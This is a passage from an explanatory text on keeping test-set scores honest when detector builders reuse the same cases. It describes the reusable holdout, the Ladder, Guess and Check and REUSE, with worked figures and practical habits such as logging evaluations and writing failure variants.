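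The formula covers a single planned comparison. A team that checks every fix makes many comparisons, and if it reuses the same cases each time, its later fixes can come to depend on those cases. The reusable holdout and the Ladder limit this by restricting what builders learn from each check.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for analysts who want to keep asking questions about a held-out set. The analysts can do anything they like with the training data, but they can reach the holdout only through a program that works as follows:

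1. An analyst asks for an average, such as a detector's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training figure.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

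With a threshold of four points, an analyst testing a filter that is 90% accurate on the training data and 88% accurate on the holdout would usually get the answer 90%. If the next version scores 95% and 87%, the analyst would get an answer of roughly 87%, and the budget would shrink by one.

When the two figures are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout case, so the analyst can't work out individual labels by comparing many answers. This applies differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data.

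Dwork and colleagues tested the program on the random data described earlier, where an ordinary holdout made a classifier with a true accuracy of 50% appear more than 63% accurate. With the reusable holdout, set to a threshold of four points and a noise level of one point, the classifier no longer overfitted the holdout, and its reported accuracy was correct to within about four points. When they gave 20 of the features a weak real connection to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

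Until the budget runs out, every answer is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a chosen distance of the true value in the population the holdout came from. Google Research puts the number of permitted uses at roughly the square of the number of holdout cases.

That growth rate leaves out very large constants. Suppose a team wants to ask 100 questions with a budget of ten, and wants 95% confidence that every answer is within ten points of the truth. The theorem by Dwork and colleagues requires about 14 million holdout cases. By a standard bound, using a fresh sample for each question would require only about 41,500 cases in total. The settings in the experiment worked, but they were too weak for the proof to apply.

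Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, call this gap between theory and practice a major obstacle to using such methods. They propose an alternative, Guess and Check, in which the analyst uses any method to produce an estimate and a margin of error, and a program checks them against a holdout set. Each failed check widens the margins that the program can guarantee later. In their tests, Guess and Check gave far tighter guarantees than the worst-case theory and outperformed the use of fresh samples, even with modestly sized datasets.

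The reusable holdout is awkward to use with repeated fixing, because the fixes drive the development score far above the true one. In the ten-version example, the gap passes four points at version 4. If the sealed set were the holdout, each version from 4 to 10 would probably use one unit of the budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wrote the Ladder for contest leaderboards. It needs no training data, only a record of the best score so far:

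1. Score the new version on the hidden cases.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than a set margin, round its score to a multiple of the margin, release it and make it the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If the team in the example had put its 1,000 sealed messages behind a Ladder with a margin of one point, it would have seen scores of 80%, 82%, 84% and 85% for the first four versions, and 85% for all six later ones. The team would have learned that its fixes had stopped helping, without seeing small differences that it could tune the detector to.

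The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score is close to the true score of the best version so far. Because it guarantees nothing about the other versions, it can allow an unlimited number of submissions. With k submissions and n cases, its error is at most of order (log(kn) / n)<sup>1/3</sup>, compared with √(k/n) for exact scores. The guarantee is still loose for small test sets. With 4,000 cases and 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 20 points, whatever the margin.

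The method does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets its own margin at one standard error of the difference between the new version and the previous best. They attacked it with their vote of random lists, combining only the lists that had set a new record. The inflation was no larger than one would expect from picking the luckiest list.

They then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Two of the top ten places changed in the final ranking, and three changed in the public ranking. The differences between neighbouring entries were too small to be statistically significant, so the Ladder did almost no harm to the contest's rankings. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, this test did not show how well the Ladder prevents it.

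A margin of one standard error is a weak test, because about 15% of useless changes would pass it even on a fresh set of cases. Detector builders tend to want several scores, such as one for each failure type. Allouah and Duchi found that the protection weakens as the number of separate scores grows, so a team should release only a few.

### A stricter test for each fix

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, combines limited feedback with a significance test. The builder learns only whether REUSE has accepted a change. For each proposed change, REUSE counts the cases on which the old and new versions differ and calculates the probability that the new version would win at least that many of them by luck. If the versions differ on ten cases and the new one wins nine, the probability is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

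One per cent would be convincing for a single planned test, but not for the fiftieth proposal on the same cases. REUSE therefore divides a total error allowance, usually 5%, among all the possible sequences of acceptances and rejections, so the standard rises as the search goes on. For example, with 2,000 cases, one proposal per round and versions that differ on 9% of cases, the first proposal needs a true gain of about two points to pass reliably, according to a formula from Sun and colleagues. The fiftieth needs about six points if the method has already accepted ten proposals.

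In the forest-cover experiment, these were the average results with 2,000 reused cases:

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes per run | Useless changes accepted in 30 runs | True gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best proposal that raises the score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points |
| Significance test at 5% for each proposal | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points |

The ordinary significance test is much easier to adopt and removed almost all the useless changes, though it gives no guarantee for the whole run. With 10,000 cases, it accepted three useless changes in 30 runs and had the highest average gain of all the methods, at 7.2 points. The experiment covered one classification task, so the trade-off could differ for a detector whose fixes each affect only a few cases. REUSE would reject many real fixes for rare failure types because a test set of ordinary size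 contains too few examples of those failures.

Small test sets are a particular problem in medicine, where expert labels are expensive. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) proposes related procedures for developers who want to use the same test data to get approval for a series of changes. Ullman, in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis*, suggests that this research could help in tests of automatic threat-recognition systems. He also warns that adding noise is not always enough, because analysts can often overfit even when the answers are very noisy.

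### Why protected scores can still mislead

All these guarantees apply only to the population the hidden cases came from. If SpamAssassin's developers had hidden their mail collection behind a perfect Ladder, the released scores would have been accurate for mail like that in the collection, but the date rule and the three rules that misfired on Japanese mail would still have looked harmless.

The methods also assume that builders never see the hidden cases. Anyone who reads the filter's mistakes on the holdout and writes rules to fix them gets far more information than a score would give. A team that fixes failures by hand therefore needs one set of cases to read and another that only a program can read.

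### Working habits

One useful precaution that needs no special software is to log every look at a test set, with the date, the version, the scores and any change that followed. Bertran and colleagues' error bound depends on the number of attempts and new best scores, and REUSE depends on the number of proposals and acceptances, so nobody can apply either afterwards without a log. The case for a log comes from this theory, not from an experiment comparing teams with and without one.

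A team can limit how many times it evaluates a detector on the test set, as the 2026 deepfake contest did by allowing a single submission. Hopf and colleagues also limited the contest's validation set to 100 images, so that labelling them by hand would give a team little extra training data.

Before fixing a failure, the builders can write several new variants of it, including innocent inputs that look similar. They use some while writing the fix and keep the rest to test it. Writing the variants first is better because someone who has just written a rule knows what it matches and may unconsciously choose examples that fit. The order is only advice, but there is good evidence for including innocent variants, since Akhi's repaired prompt classifier learned to flag a format instead of an attack.

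Testing on a handful of variants can expose a narrow fix but can't prove that a fix is broad. If the detector catches all of k randomly chosen variants, the 95% lower confidence limit for the share of the failure type that it covers is 0.05<sup>1/k</sup>, which is 55% for five variants and 74% for ten. Variants written by one person are seldom a random sample, so they give weaker assurance than this. Asking a colleague to write some of them should help.

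After every fix, the team should run the detector on innocent cases that closely resemble the failures and on a large sample of ordinary ones. The look-alikes show whether the fix relies on a shortcut, and the ordinary sample shows how often it causes false alarms in normal use. For a spam filter, a few hundred ordinary messages are too few to reveal a rare false alarm. If a new rule flags none of n innocent messages, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 messages with none flagged. Innocent messages are easy to collect, since most mail is legitimate, but the team must not keep adjusting the rule until it passes on the same 3,000.

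Once the builders have used a failure case to write a fix, they can move it to a regression suite, a set of tests that software engineers keep for fixed bugs. The suite catches later changes that undo earlier fixes, but the builders should report its results as pass or fail and leave them out of the detector's score.

The team then needs new failures to work on. A random sample of current inputs is a better source than user complaints alone, because it includes failures nobody noticed and represents common types in proportion to how often they occur. The team should score the current version on the whole sample before anyone reads the mistakes, so that the sample also serves as a fresh test.
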